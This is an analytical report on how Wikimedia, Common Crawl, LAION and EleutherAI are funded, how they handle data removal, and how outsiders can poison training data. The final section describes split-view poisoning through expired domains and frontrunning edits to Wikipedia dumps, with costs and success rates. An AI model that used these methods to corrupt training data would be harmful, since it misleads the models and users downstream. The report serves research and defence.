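Only a small part of this money goes to running the servers. In the year to June 2023, the Wikimedia Foundation spent $3.1 million on internet hosting, $101.3 million on salaries and benefits, and $24.4 million on grants (Wikimedia Foundation, 2023). The hosting figure excludes pay for the engineers who maintain the servers, so it understates the cost of keeping Wikipedia online, but the Foundation could still cut a great deal of spending before it had to shut anything down.

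Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, brought in only 4% of the Foundation's revenue in the year to June 2025. It had revenue of $8.3 million, up 148% from about $3.3 million the year before, and expenses of $4.4 million. This was its first full year of profit, and the Foundation has now recovered its original investment.

The partnerships that Enterprise announced in January 2026, after the financial year had closed, may raise that share, although some of the contracts may be older. The Foundation does not appear to have published what any customer pays.

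Customers pay for convenience, because the articles themselves are free. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations under the same terms. Wikimedia Enterprise (2025) also gives away some of the convenience by publishing English and French articles, already divided into sections and labelled fields, on Kaggle, a website for machine learning practitioners. This free set was updated in May 2026, but it leaves out the references, which paying customers can get. A company that finds the price too high can use the monthly dump instead, so Enterprise can't charge anything close to what Wikipedia is worth to an AI company.

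### Automated traffic and human visits

Companies can also copy Wikipedia page by page with their own crawlers, which costs the Foundation more than a download of the dump. The Foundation reported in April 2025 that bandwidth for images and other media had grown 50% since January 2024, mainly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic.

The difference arises because people mostly read popular articles, which the Foundation's smaller data centres can deliver from temporary copies. A bot collecting everything also requests obscure pages, and those requests go to a main data centre, which has to do more work to answer them. The Foundation has not published the cost of the extra load. Its hosting cost $3.1 million in 2023, so the bill for machines and bandwidth is unlikely to threaten its finances. The larger burden may be the time its engineers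 spend keeping the site available.

Human visits are falling, and that could eventually do more damage. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, calculates that Wikimedia's annual page views, excluding known bots, fell 9%, from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025 (The Signpost, 2026). His essay, written with help from an AI model, also cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that visits to Wikipedia fell 23% between 2022 and 2025. The two measures use different methods and cover different periods.

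Henner argues that the Foundation raises money through banners on the site, so fewer visitors will mean fewer donations. Readers are also the people most likely to become editors, and he finds that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. An AI assistant can answer a question from Wikipedia's text without the user seeing a banner or an edit button. But Henner doubts that AI summaries explain most of the decline, and points to younger people's habits instead.

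So far donations have not fallen with visits. Cash donations rose from $160.5 million in the year to June 2022 to $168.2 million two years later, and total revenue then reached its record. Banners do bring in income, but past donors may give again even after they start visiting less, so a fall in donations could take years to appear in the accounts.

### Grants and donated computing at LAION and EleutherAI

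LAION's budget is hard to establish because German law does not generally require registered associations to publish their accounts, and because much of LAION's support comes as computing time rather than money. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, gave the volunteers free use of its cloud computers in LAION's early days, then trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data. LAION's researchers have also used publicly funded supercomputers at Jülich, in western Germany.

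EleutherAI started in a similar way. Google let its volunteers use specialised AI chips through a research programme, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the processors for its largest early model. When EleutherAI incorporated in 2023, its backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design company Canva, the cloud company Lambda and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub.

LAION and EleutherAI both relied on Stability AI at about the same time. Stability AI then ran short of money, and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. Both groups survived and have since published new datasets. Their other supporters and low fixed costs probably helped. A volunteer group without computers can wait for the next grant because it doesn't have to pay salaries every month.

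### The free-rider problem

Common Crawl spent $1.33 million in 2024, according to its accounts. Press reports put that year's revenue at OpenAI, which has used Common Crawl's data, at about $3.7 billion, or roughly $420,000 an hour. At that rate, OpenAI took in the equivalent of Common Crawl's annual spending about every three hours, and of its own $250,000 gift to Common Crawl in about 36 minutes. No one outside OpenAI knows how much its 2024 models depended on Common Crawl. OpenAI lost billions of dollars that year, but it could clearly have afforded to pay more.

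Economists call this a free-rider problem, which arises when people can benefit from something whether or not they help pay for it. *The Atlantic*, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, named six companies that had trained models on the archive: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Suppose the archive is worth $1 million a year more to each of them than the next best source. Together they gain $6 million from something that costs $1.33 million in cash, so an equal share of about $221,000 each would be a bargain. But any one company can keep its $221,000 and hope that the other five will pay $265,000 each, in which case it still gets the full $1 million benefit. No company would pay the whole $1.33 million for a $1 million benefit, so if all six hold back, the archive closes and all of them lose.

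The donor lists fit this pattern in part. OpenAI and Anthropic gave cash and Amazon gave hosting, while Google, Meta and Nvidia do not appear among the large donors in 2023 or 2024. But the archive did not close. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that if one member of a group gains more from a shared good than its whole cost, that member has a reason to pay for all of it. Elbaz did so for fifteen years, though his reasons had little to do with profit. An AI company might do the same if the archive were worth $5 million a year to it.

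A company also has reason to hold back because its money would help its competitors, and if it has a good crawler of its own, it might not mind if they lost their free source. Donors are more likely to give Common Crawl enough to keep running than enough to be well protected, because a new crawl is useful to them at once, while an outside security review mostly prevents harm that might never occur and that would fall on many other users. The usual remedies are to charge users or to spread the cost through public funds or levies. Charging would work badly for Common Crawl, because anyone who had paid for the files could pass them on, legally or in practice, and because its purpose is to give the data away.

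### If a donor, a host or a customer changes course

Without the Elbaz foundation's $500,000, Common Crawl would have run a deficit of about $359,000 in 2024. It had $1.47 million in cash at the end of that year, enough to cover the same deficit for four years if the other donors kept giving. If OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped, the cash would last about 20 months. Common Crawl has hired since then, so both periods are probably shorter now unless its income has grown too.

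If Common Crawl lost funding, it would probably cut consultants first, since they were the largest cost it could cut quickly. The crawl could continue for longer, because in 2021 Common Crawl kept it running for $151,000 with one main contractor. Newer work, such as the opt-out registry, the language projects and answering publishers, would be at greater risk, so Common Crawl might keep collecting pages but become worse at dealing with their owners.

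The equivalent danger for the Wikimedia Foundation is a slow decline in giving, since it has no single donor whose departure would matter this much. If donations fell by 23%, matching Similarweb's estimate of the fall in visits, the Foundation would lose about $39 million a year. It would probably cut grants and new software long before it cut spending on servers. If LAION or EleutherAI lost a donor of computing power, new datasets and experiments would stop first. Existing files would stay online as long as Hugging Face hosted them.

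Losing free storage would be a more immediate threat to Common Crawl. At Amazon's list price, storing the whole archive would cost nearly twice its 2024 cash budget. Keeping a new monthly crawl of about 108 tebibytes would cost around $30,000 a year, so Common Crawl could afford to store recent crawls but not the whole archive. It would probably delete the older crawls or move them to slower, cheaper storage. That would hurt historians and anyone trying to check what a model was trained on years ago.

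Common Crawl could also make downloaders pay Amazon's transfer charges, as it did when it first released data in 2011. The charges would barely affect a large lab but might force a student to give up. An additional host would reduce the danger. In April 2026 Common Crawl began experimenting with distributing a crawl through Hugging Face as well as Amazon, but this is far from a second copy of the whole archive. LAION's tables of links are far smaller and would be much easier to move. Wikimedia runs its own data centres, so it does not depend on a host's subsidy.

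A paying customer would have little leverage over Wikimedia now. If one company accounted for half of Wikimedia Enterprise's revenue and then left, the Foundation would lose about 2% of its income. Enterprise would cut its own staff or features first, and Wikipedia's readers would notice no change. Customers could gain leverage if sales kept growing at close to 148% a year while donations fell.

Even then, a customer would be unlikely to demand changes to articles, because the Foundation's staff do not write them. It would be more likely to influence what the Foundation's engineers work on. They might improve the paid stream and let the free dumps become slower or less complete, which would suit a customer whose smaller rivals rely on the dumps. A widening gap between the paid and free services would be an early sign of customers' influence. The Foundation ended its mid-month dumps in the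 same month that it announced the new partners, though nothing suggests the two are connected.

A donor with similar ambitions would be in a much stronger position at Common Crawl, where three outside donors each gave 17% of the 2024 income. A threat to withhold a gift might not stop anything at first, but it could make the staff slower to adopt a rule the donor disliked, such as stricter enforcement of publishers' opt-outs. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn the reason for the delay.

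## What happens when published data has to be withdrawn?

A data steward can delete its own files, but it cannot recall the copies other people have made, and nobody keeps a list of where they all are. Suppose the museum in the earlier example had posted a donor's home address by mistake, and Common Crawl's crawler copied the page before anyone noticed. The museum could quickly correct its website, but the address would already be in Common Crawl's archive, in the datasets that refiners made from it, on the disks of everyone who had downloaded any of these, and possibly in the weights of several models.

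### Why deletion at the source rarely reaches the copies

If Common Crawl deleted the museum's page from the crawl that Google used for C4, C4 would not change, because it is a separate set of files with a separate owner. PPC Land counts C4, FineWeb, DCLM and more than 50 other datasets built on Common Crawl, with tens of millions of downloads. According to Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (2024), C4 alone had almost 200,000 downloads from Hugging Face in July and August 2024. There were probably far fewer users, since one lab's computers may download the same files many times. Common Crawl still has no way to contact most of those users.

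With an index dataset such as LAION-5B, removing a picture from the website that hosts it stops new downloads but does not delete copies already downloaded. If LAION deletes the link instead, the picture stays online.

Models are harder to correct than datasets. Training on a page slightly adjusts billions of weights, so a donor's address on that page isn't stored in any single weight that could be deleted. The only dependable way to remove the page's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. Cheaper methods, called unlearning, adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, then compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine step for running a model on cheaper hardware.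 Models treated with methods designed to preserve general abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed before compression and 83% after it.

A model trained on trillions of words will probably never repeat a detail, such as an address, that appears in them only once. Passages that appear on hundreds of pages are a greater risk, because models memorise repeated text more readily.

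Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission did so in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Such an order works only if the regulator can identify the company and the company still controls every copy, so it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Books3

In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser collected the text of 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated e-books, and named the collection Books3. He wanted independent researchers to have a dataset comparable to the book collections that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 but never described in detail. EleutherAI included Books3 in the Pile, where it made up about 12% of the data. The Eye, a volunteer-run archive, hosted the files.

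The Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for Danish publishers, authors and other rights holders, demanded the removal of Books3 in the summer of 2023, and The Eye took it down. Hugging Face later disabled access through its own platform. These steps made Books3 harder to obtain, but the Pile, which included it, had by then been available for more than two years. Meta had named Books3 among the sources for its first Llama model. In June 2025 a federal judge in California found that a co-founder of Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021. Bloomberg, which had used Books3 to train a finance model, told the Alliance that it would leave the dataset out of future commercial versions. The Alliance probably could not expect more, since the existing model had already been trained on the books.

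The demand succeeded at the source because Books3 was a single named collection of whole pirated books on a few known hosts, and anyone could check whether the download still worked. A Dutch case a year later was similar. Sterling (2024), in *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset*, reported that the person offering the dataset removed it after agreeing to a cease-and-desist order from BREIN, a Dutch copyright group.

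The Alliance also knew where to look because EleutherAI had published a paper describing the Pile's contents. A developer that disclosed nothing would have been much harder to challenge. Takedowns therefore tend to affect the stewards that document their data best, which gives others a reason to document less.

### LAION-5B and the links to abuse images

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, identified 3,226 suspected entries. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million links in the dataset.

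Neither Thiel nor LAION's volunteers could check the suspected images by looking at them, because child abuse images are illegal in the United States and most other jurisdictions, as Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes. German law makes it a crime even to retrieve them, with narrow exceptions such as official duties. A volunteer in Hamburg who opened a suspicious link to check it could therefore have committed an offence. Thiel instead sent the images' addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images, and relied on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to confirm the results. LAION had screened its data with automatic filters before release, but without examples it could lawfully examine, it had no good way to measure what the filters missed.

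LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's data protection law required such material to be deleted immediately. A steward in this position has to act on a credible report before it can confirm the report.

To clean the dataset, LAION compared its stored image hashes with lists from Thiel, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed. LAION gives these results:

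| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel, Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, presumably because some appeared on more than one list. The two charities' lists can account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, were found only because Thiel had searched this dataset. LAION sensibly recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain such lists, but a steward that relied on them alone would have missed much of what Thiel found.

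LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to material known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead by 2024. The original dataset could have contained more abuse images than that, because hash lists contain only images that somebody has already found, and they miss resized or recompressed copies.

LAION therefore removed many more entries as a precaution. Most of the confirmed matches had an estimated probability of being unsafe above 0.95. LAION dropped the roughly 65 million entries that were above that level and had suspicious keywords in their captions. For a stricter edition, it dropped the roughly 176 million entries above 0.45. It released both editions as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. Users must now state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading either.

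The mass removal also helped people who had old copies. LAION could not publish the 2,236 links, because the list would have been a directory of illegal images. Instead, the owner of an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete whatever the new version lacks. The two versions differ by tens of millions of entries, nearly all harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which were illegal. This is the best method in any of these cases for extending a removal to copies and derived datasets, but it works only for people who choose to use it.

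The campaign group Human Rights Watch separately sent LAION 399 links to pages that might expose private information about children. LAION could confirm only some but removed every link that matched. The children's photographs stayed online wherever their families or schools had posted them.

LAION also criticised how it learned of the problem. Bloomberg told LAION about Thiel's findings a day before publication, although by LAION's account Stanford had known for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn an organisation privately so that it can fix a fault before the public learns of it. That makes sense here too, because a day or two's notice would have let LAION withdraw the dataset before the news drew attention to it. Delaying publication for long would have been harder to justify, because people were still downloading the links.

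Withdrawing and cleaning the dataset did not change the image generators that had already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements. Thiel next asked companies to stop distributing models that could still produce abuse images. Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in the same week that LAION released the cleaned dataset, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

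### Common Crawl and the news publishers

The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles, and later counted at least 16 million records from its websites in the archive. That November a *Times* spokesman said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance made a similar request in July 2024. By September it had announced that Common Crawl had stopped copying its members' sites and would review the existing archive. In December Common Crawl's lawyer wrote to the Alliance that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Common Crawl gave other publishers figures of 50%, then 70%, then 80%.

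Alex Reisner examined the archive for *The Atlantic* in November 2025 and found many articles from the *Times*, the Danish publishers and others still there. According to PPC Land's account of the investigation, the storage system records the date each file last changed, and no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. This is strong evidence that no pages had been removed since then, because removing a page means replacing the whole file, which would give it a new date.

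Reisner also found that the search page on Common Crawl's website returned wrong results. A search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles. More than 1,000 other domains produced similar results, and many of them belonged to publishers that had sent legal requests. At least one publisher had checked the search page and concluded that its articles were gone.

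Skrenta denied that Common Crawl had lied to anyone. He said Common Crawl cannot edit the archive's WARC files "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the site out of later crawls and blocks access to the old pages through its public search tools and indexes. He added that nobody had ever claimed this work was instantaneous or complete.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's letter. If nobody can edit the files, Common Crawl had removed none of the Danish articles "from the data archive", rather than 50%. The figure may have referred to entries in the index, but Skrenta did not tell Reisner where it came from. The explanation also does not fit easily with a Dutch announcement made on the day of his reply. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* recounts that BREIN said Common Crawl was removing more than two million Dutch news articles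 from its database. BREIN may have mistaken removal from the index for deletion, as the publisher who used the search page did.

For each web address, Common Crawl's index gives the file that contains the page and the page's position in that file. Deleting an index entry stops someone from looking up a single article, but it does not stop an AI developer who downloads the files in bulk and reads them from beginning to end, as Hugging Face did for FineWeb. Hiding a page this way therefore mainly affects researchers and the publisher's own checks, and has little effect on the use that publishers objected to.

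| What the steward does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stops crawling the site | Later crawls leave it out | Every page in earlier crawls |
| Hides pages from the index | Searches find nothing | The pages, for anyone who downloads whole files |
| Deletes pages from the files | New downloads lack them | Earlier downloads, derived datasets and models |
| Publishes a list of removals | Cooperating users can delete their copies | Copies held by everyone else |

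Archivists can alter or delete data they call "immutable", but they follow a rule against doing so. The rule is useful because a historian or a court can rely on an old web page only if nobody has altered the file, and researchers can repeat an experiment only if the data stays the same. Common Crawl nevertheless reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time, as News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) points out.

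Removing a publisher's pages from the archive would be a large but feasible job. A recent crawl consists of roughly 100,000 compressed files of about a gigabyte each. If a newspaper has 200,000 pages spread at random among them, the average file contains two, and about 86% contain at least one, so removing one big publisher means rewriting most of the crawl. A rented machine that copied one gigabyte a second, skipping the unwanted pages, could process the crawl in about 28 hours. Rewriting all 10 petabytes of the archive would take about 2,800 machine-hours, or $14,000 at $5 an hour. Writing and testing the software, rebuilding the index and the text files, and checking the result would probably cost more than the machines. For an organisation that spent $1.33 million in 2024, doing this for every request would be expensive, but it could afford to process requests in batches once or twice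 a year.

Publishers became more forceful in 2026. The News/Media Alliance, which represents American newspapers and magazines, wrote to Common Crawl on 29 April that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete content on request and to forbid the use of its archive for AI. It also criticised the opt-out registry, which Common Crawl (2025) had presented as a way to alert users who did not know about the legal requests. The Alliance replied that the link to the registry was one of 27 at the bottom of the home page, and that the registry carried no instruction to avoid the listed content.

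The ban on AI use is the hardest of these demands to defend. It would cover academic and nonprofit models as well as commercial ones, and Common Crawl could do little to enforce it because anyone can download the files without an account. A clear warning on the registry would cost almost nothing. Common Crawl's terms already require users to cover its losses if their AI work leads to a copyright claim, so it has evidently considered its own risk.

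In June 2026 lawyers for Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US digital publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. They accused Common Crawl of confirming that it was following removal instructions and then, after long delays, blaming the cost of technical problems. They suggested that these statements might amount to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. That claim may be more dangerous to Common Crawl than the copyright claim, because it depends on what Common Crawl told publishers rather than on whether copying web pages for research is fair use.

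*US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. By then the registry included more than 900 news websites under the News/Media Alliance's entry, so Common Crawl had acted on at least that part of the April letter. Neither letter appears to have drawn a public reply or led to a lawsuit against Common Crawl by early December 2026. In the meantime, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, the *New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave Software, which makes a web browser and search engine, of selling scraped news to AI companies. Publishers may find it easier to pursue a company that sells such material than a charity that gives it away.

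### The Hamburg rulings

LAION is the only one of these stewards whose copying has produced a full court ruling. The photographer Robert Kneschke first asked LAION to remove his pictures. Its lawyers replied that it stored no images and billed him €887 for making an unjustified claim. He sued in 2023 over one photograph, a watermarked preview from the agency Bigstock.

LAION downloaded the preview in 2021 to check whether the picture matched its caption, then published only the link and the description. Hamburg's regional court ruled in September 2024 that the download was a copy under copyright law but was lawful, because German law allows noncommercial research organisations to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns). The court counted building a free dataset as research and found that Kneschke had not shown that a company controlled LAION.

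The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. It applied the research exception and also a broader one that covers commercial data mining unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. Bigstock's terms, written in ordinary prose, forbade automated copying, but the court was not persuaded that software available in 2021 could have read and applied them. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

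Kneschke's case concerned the copy of his photograph that LAION made while building the dataset. The Hamburg courts did not decide whether a company may train a commercial model on the photograph. The rulings also don't help Common Crawl much, because it publishes the pages themselves, while LAION published only links.

Publishers' rights depend heavily on the country. Digital Content Next's lawyers argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", but the EU's exception for commercial data mining is one, and a publisher that states its refusal badly may lose its right to object. The US has no equivalent rule, and courts there decide case by case whether copying is fair use. A steward with users in both places would be safer treating any clear request as valid, whatever its form.

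### Live passwords and keys

Leaked passwords and access keys create a different kind of removal problem. In February 2025 Truffle Security, which makes software for finding them, reported that it had scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 crawl, about 400 terabytes of pages, and found 11,908 that still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages. One key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

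Web developers had left the keys in the code of public pages, where any visitor could have read them, and Common Crawl's crawler copied them along with the rest of each page. Many of the keys would never reach a language model, because the people who refine the data for training usually discard a page's code. But the archive made it possible to search billions of pages for keys in a single pass.

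The right first response was to cancel the keys rather than delete them from the crawl, because other people already had copies of the crawl and the original pages were still online. Cancelling a key makes every copy of it useless at once, including copies that nobody knows about. Truffle Security therefore contacted the companies whose customers were most affected and helped them cancel or replace several thousand keys. An embarrassing photograph or a home address has no equivalent remedy, so a steward has more reason to delete those quickly.

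### What site blocking does to coverage

Publishers who cannot get old pages deleted can still refuse to supply new ones. According to PPC Land, the 1,000 most popular websites blocked CCBot more widely than any other scraper, including OpenAI's, in the year to November 2025. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that, within about a year, robots.txt files had come to fully restrict at least 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

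After a newspaper blocks Common Crawl's crawler, the archive still offers the articles collected earlier but adds no new ones. Developers who rely on the archive get an increasingly dated picture of the news, and the newspaper has no control over its old articles.

Excluding sites that opt out of AI training has had little effect on general AI models so far. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (COLM 2025), Fan and colleagues compared models with 1.5 billion weights trained with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, and found almost no loss of general knowledge. Performance did fall in specialised fields such as biomedical research when the researchers excluded the major publishers. The general result may not hold for the largest models or for 2026, because the models tested were small and many more sites have opted out since.

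A test of general knowledge cannot measure what historians lose when local news goes unarchived. Techdirt's *internet archive* page quotes an analysis by the journalism site Nieman Lab that found more than 340 local US news sites limiting the Internet Archive's access by May 2026. Large chains such as USA Today Co. and McClatchy own many of them. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive instead of paying for them. A model can learn the result of a national election from thousands of pages, but a town council's vote may appear in only one local newspaper. If that newspaper closes and the Archive has no copy, the record may disappear.

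Publishers may not gain much from blocking either. PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor* (2026) cites research in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 23.1% of their monthly visits, while AI systems cited them as often as before. The effect of blocking is hard to separate from other differences between publishers, but the finding suggests that blocking is a poor substitute for removal. A steward that reliably deleted old pages might persuade some site owners not to block its crawler.

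### What a workable removal procedure needs

A steward first has to establish that the person requesting removal has the right to do so. According to the Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* page, requests should include the web addresses, the period to be excluded and the period when the requester controlled the site. The period of control matters because websites change owners. Someone who buys a closed newspaper's domain should not be able to erase its reporting, and a politician should not be able to remove an old promise by claiming copyright in it. The Archive reviews each request and guarantees no outcome. Common Crawl and LAION could adopt the same rule, as long as they explain refusals.

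How quickly a steward acts should depend on the harm the data could cause. Suspected abuse images justify withdrawing a whole dataset within hours, as LAION did. If the data contains working passwords, the steward should first alert their owner or the company that issued them. Private addresses and photographs of children need attention within days. Copyright requests can wait for a scheduled rewrite of the archive, perhaps every six months, if the steward announces the date and keeps to it. Researchers who find a problem should be able to report it privately to a named person, so that the steward doesn't learn of it from a journalist, as LAION did.

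The steward then has to describe accurately what it has done. "Removed" has meant at least three things in Common Crawl's dealings with publishers. The steward could state separately in a notice whether it has stopped crawling the site, hidden its pages from the index or deleted them from the files, and give a date for each. It could also publish the old hash, the new hash and a general reason for every file it replaces. Researchers could then see which files had changed, and the publisher could ask an independent expert to search a random sample of files for its pages.

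The steward needs to publish removals in a form that software can apply, so that they reach derived datasets. For ordinary websites this can be a dated list of addresses, which the opt-out registry already partly provides. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes how the makers of Apertus, the Swiss open model, removed sites from existing crawl data after those sites opted out. The method is therefore practical even for a publicly funded project. For illegal or private material, where a list would itself do harm, LAION's comparison with a cleaned release is safer. Hugging Face could help with both by showing a warning on any derived dataset whose owner has not applied the latest removals.

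None of this works if the steward cannot identify the user. Baack proposed that Common Crawl require users to credit it, which would make derived datasets and models easier to trace. Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the recommendation and did not plan to adopt it, because policing users was not Common Crawl's job: "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." But a credit requirement would be useful even with little policing, because the next time data was removed, Common Crawl could identify the developers who had complied, and they are also the most likely to act on the removal.

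## How can an outsider put false or harmful data into these sources?

An outsider can put false material into these datasets without breaking into anyone's computers, because the stewards copy most of their content from places that strangers control. Anyone can register a website, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. Outsiders have three main routes, each exploiting a different kind of trust.

| Route | What users of the data trust | Why the trust can fail | Main sources exposed |
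|---|---|---|---|
| Split-view poisoning | A listed address still leads to what the steward saw there | The website's owner or content may have changed | LAION's lists and other index datasets |
| Frontrunning poisoning | Volunteers have corrected the text in a dump | The dump may copy a bad edit before anyone reverses it | Wikipedia |
| Flooding the open web | Most pages a crawler finds are honest, and filters remove the rest | One publisher can run hundreds of sites, and filters rarely test for truth | Common Crawl and datasets derived from it |

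*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) named the first two routes and provided the first measurements of them. Earlier research on data poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effect on the model. Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or ETH Zurich, asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could alter the data.

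### Links that lead to something new

LAION's list contains the address of a photograph on the small museum's website, next to the caption "main staircase". If the museum closes and stops paying for its domain name, somebody else can register the name and put any picture at that address. This is *split-view poisoning*, in which the steward and the user see different content under the same entry. The new owner cannot change the caption, which is in LAION's table, but the researchers' experiments suggest that controlling the pictures alone is enough to mislead a model.

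In 2022 Carlini and colleagues checked ten image datasets for expired domains. In LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, expired domains accounted for 0.71% of the images, or nearly three million. At 2023 prices, someone could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 41,000, for no more than $60 a year. The same was true of COYO-700M, a similar list from the South Korean company Kakao Brain, where 0.01% is about 75,000 images.

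Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their links point to expired domains. In PubFig, a list of celebrity photographs from 2010, the share was 6.48%. New lists can be exposed too. When the researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. Kakao Brain had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and some of the websites had disappeared in the meantime.

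This matters only if people still download the datasets, so the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and recorded requests for the images the domains used to host. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the domains could have corrupted. They answered every request with a "not found" error and put up a page explaining the study, with a contact address. Nobody had written to that address by the time they published.

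The count is probably low, because the researchers assumed that each download came from a single internet address. This kind of attack is also limited, because changing a picture affects only people who download it after the change. A lab that has kept its own copy since 2021 is not affected by a domain that lapsed in 2022.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching two datasets for domains that had both changed hands and started serving different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, a Google dataset from 2018, and none in LAION-400M. The one they found belonged to a speculator whose site answered every request with an advertisement.

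The result for LAION-400M is the weaker of the two. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed at least slightly, and these were spread across 4.2 million domains. The researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changes. Some still had their original owners and others were for sale, and none looked malicious. A careful attacker could easily have changed a few thousand images on the remaining domains without being noticed. The search also doesn't cover changes made since then.

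The reviewers who accepted the paper for a leading security conference had a different objection, which was that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so the paper had not exposed a flaw in any established protection. The researchers replied that such checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The reviewers were right that the remedy was old, since software distributors have published hashes of their files for decades. But the reply matters more for judging the stewards, because it means that a small institution and the large companies that published similar lists had all gone without an easy, well-known protection.

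After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes of the original images: two Google collections, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check images against hashes to img2dataset, the program which had made about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

The hashes protect only users who choose to check them. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one, and strict checking shrinks the dataset. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper, including the image links that accompany RefinedWeb, repeated the earlier mistake of providing no hashes. LAION's newer list of 1.3 billion video addresses has the same structure as its image lists, so its users need the same protection.

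### Bad edits in a Wikipedia dump

Wikipedia's volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, but a dump of the site keeps whatever each article contained when it was copied. *Frontrunning poisoning* means making a bad edit shortly before an article is copied, so that the edit stays in the dump even after a volunteer removes it from the live site. The name comes from finance, where a frontrunner trades just before a large order they know is coming.

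When Carlini and colleagues studied the system, Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia over nearly a day, on a public schedule and in a consistent order. The schedule was reasonable, since regular users of the dumps need to know when to expect them. But together with the consistent order, it let an outsider estimate when the copying would reach a particular article.

The researchers studied 18 months of the English Wikipedia's public edit history, up to June 2022, without making any edits themselves. They used editors' comments to identify reversals, and found that about 32% came more than an hour after the edit they undid. They combined these delays with the predictability of the copying to estimate that an attacker could have corrupted 6.5% of the articles in a dump.

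The 6.5% figure is closer to an average chance of success. If somebody had made one bad edit to every article, about 6.5% of those edits would have ended up in the dump. It does not mean that 6.5% of Wikipedia was false, or that a known 6.5% of articles had no protection. The English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles at the time, so this would have required millions of edits in a day, many times the site's normal volume. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit, and administrators block vandals. The researchers accept that these defences would probably prevent anyone from reaching 6.5%.

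They also chose the best timing in hindsight, which raises the estimate a little, but other assumptions lower it. They assumed that each reversal undid the most recent edit, although the vandalism may have been there longer, and they allowed only one attempt per article, although a determined person could try again. Edit limits and bans protect well against someone corrupting a large share of the encyclopedia, but much less well against someone corrupting a handful of articles on one subject, so the realistic danger is to particular topics.

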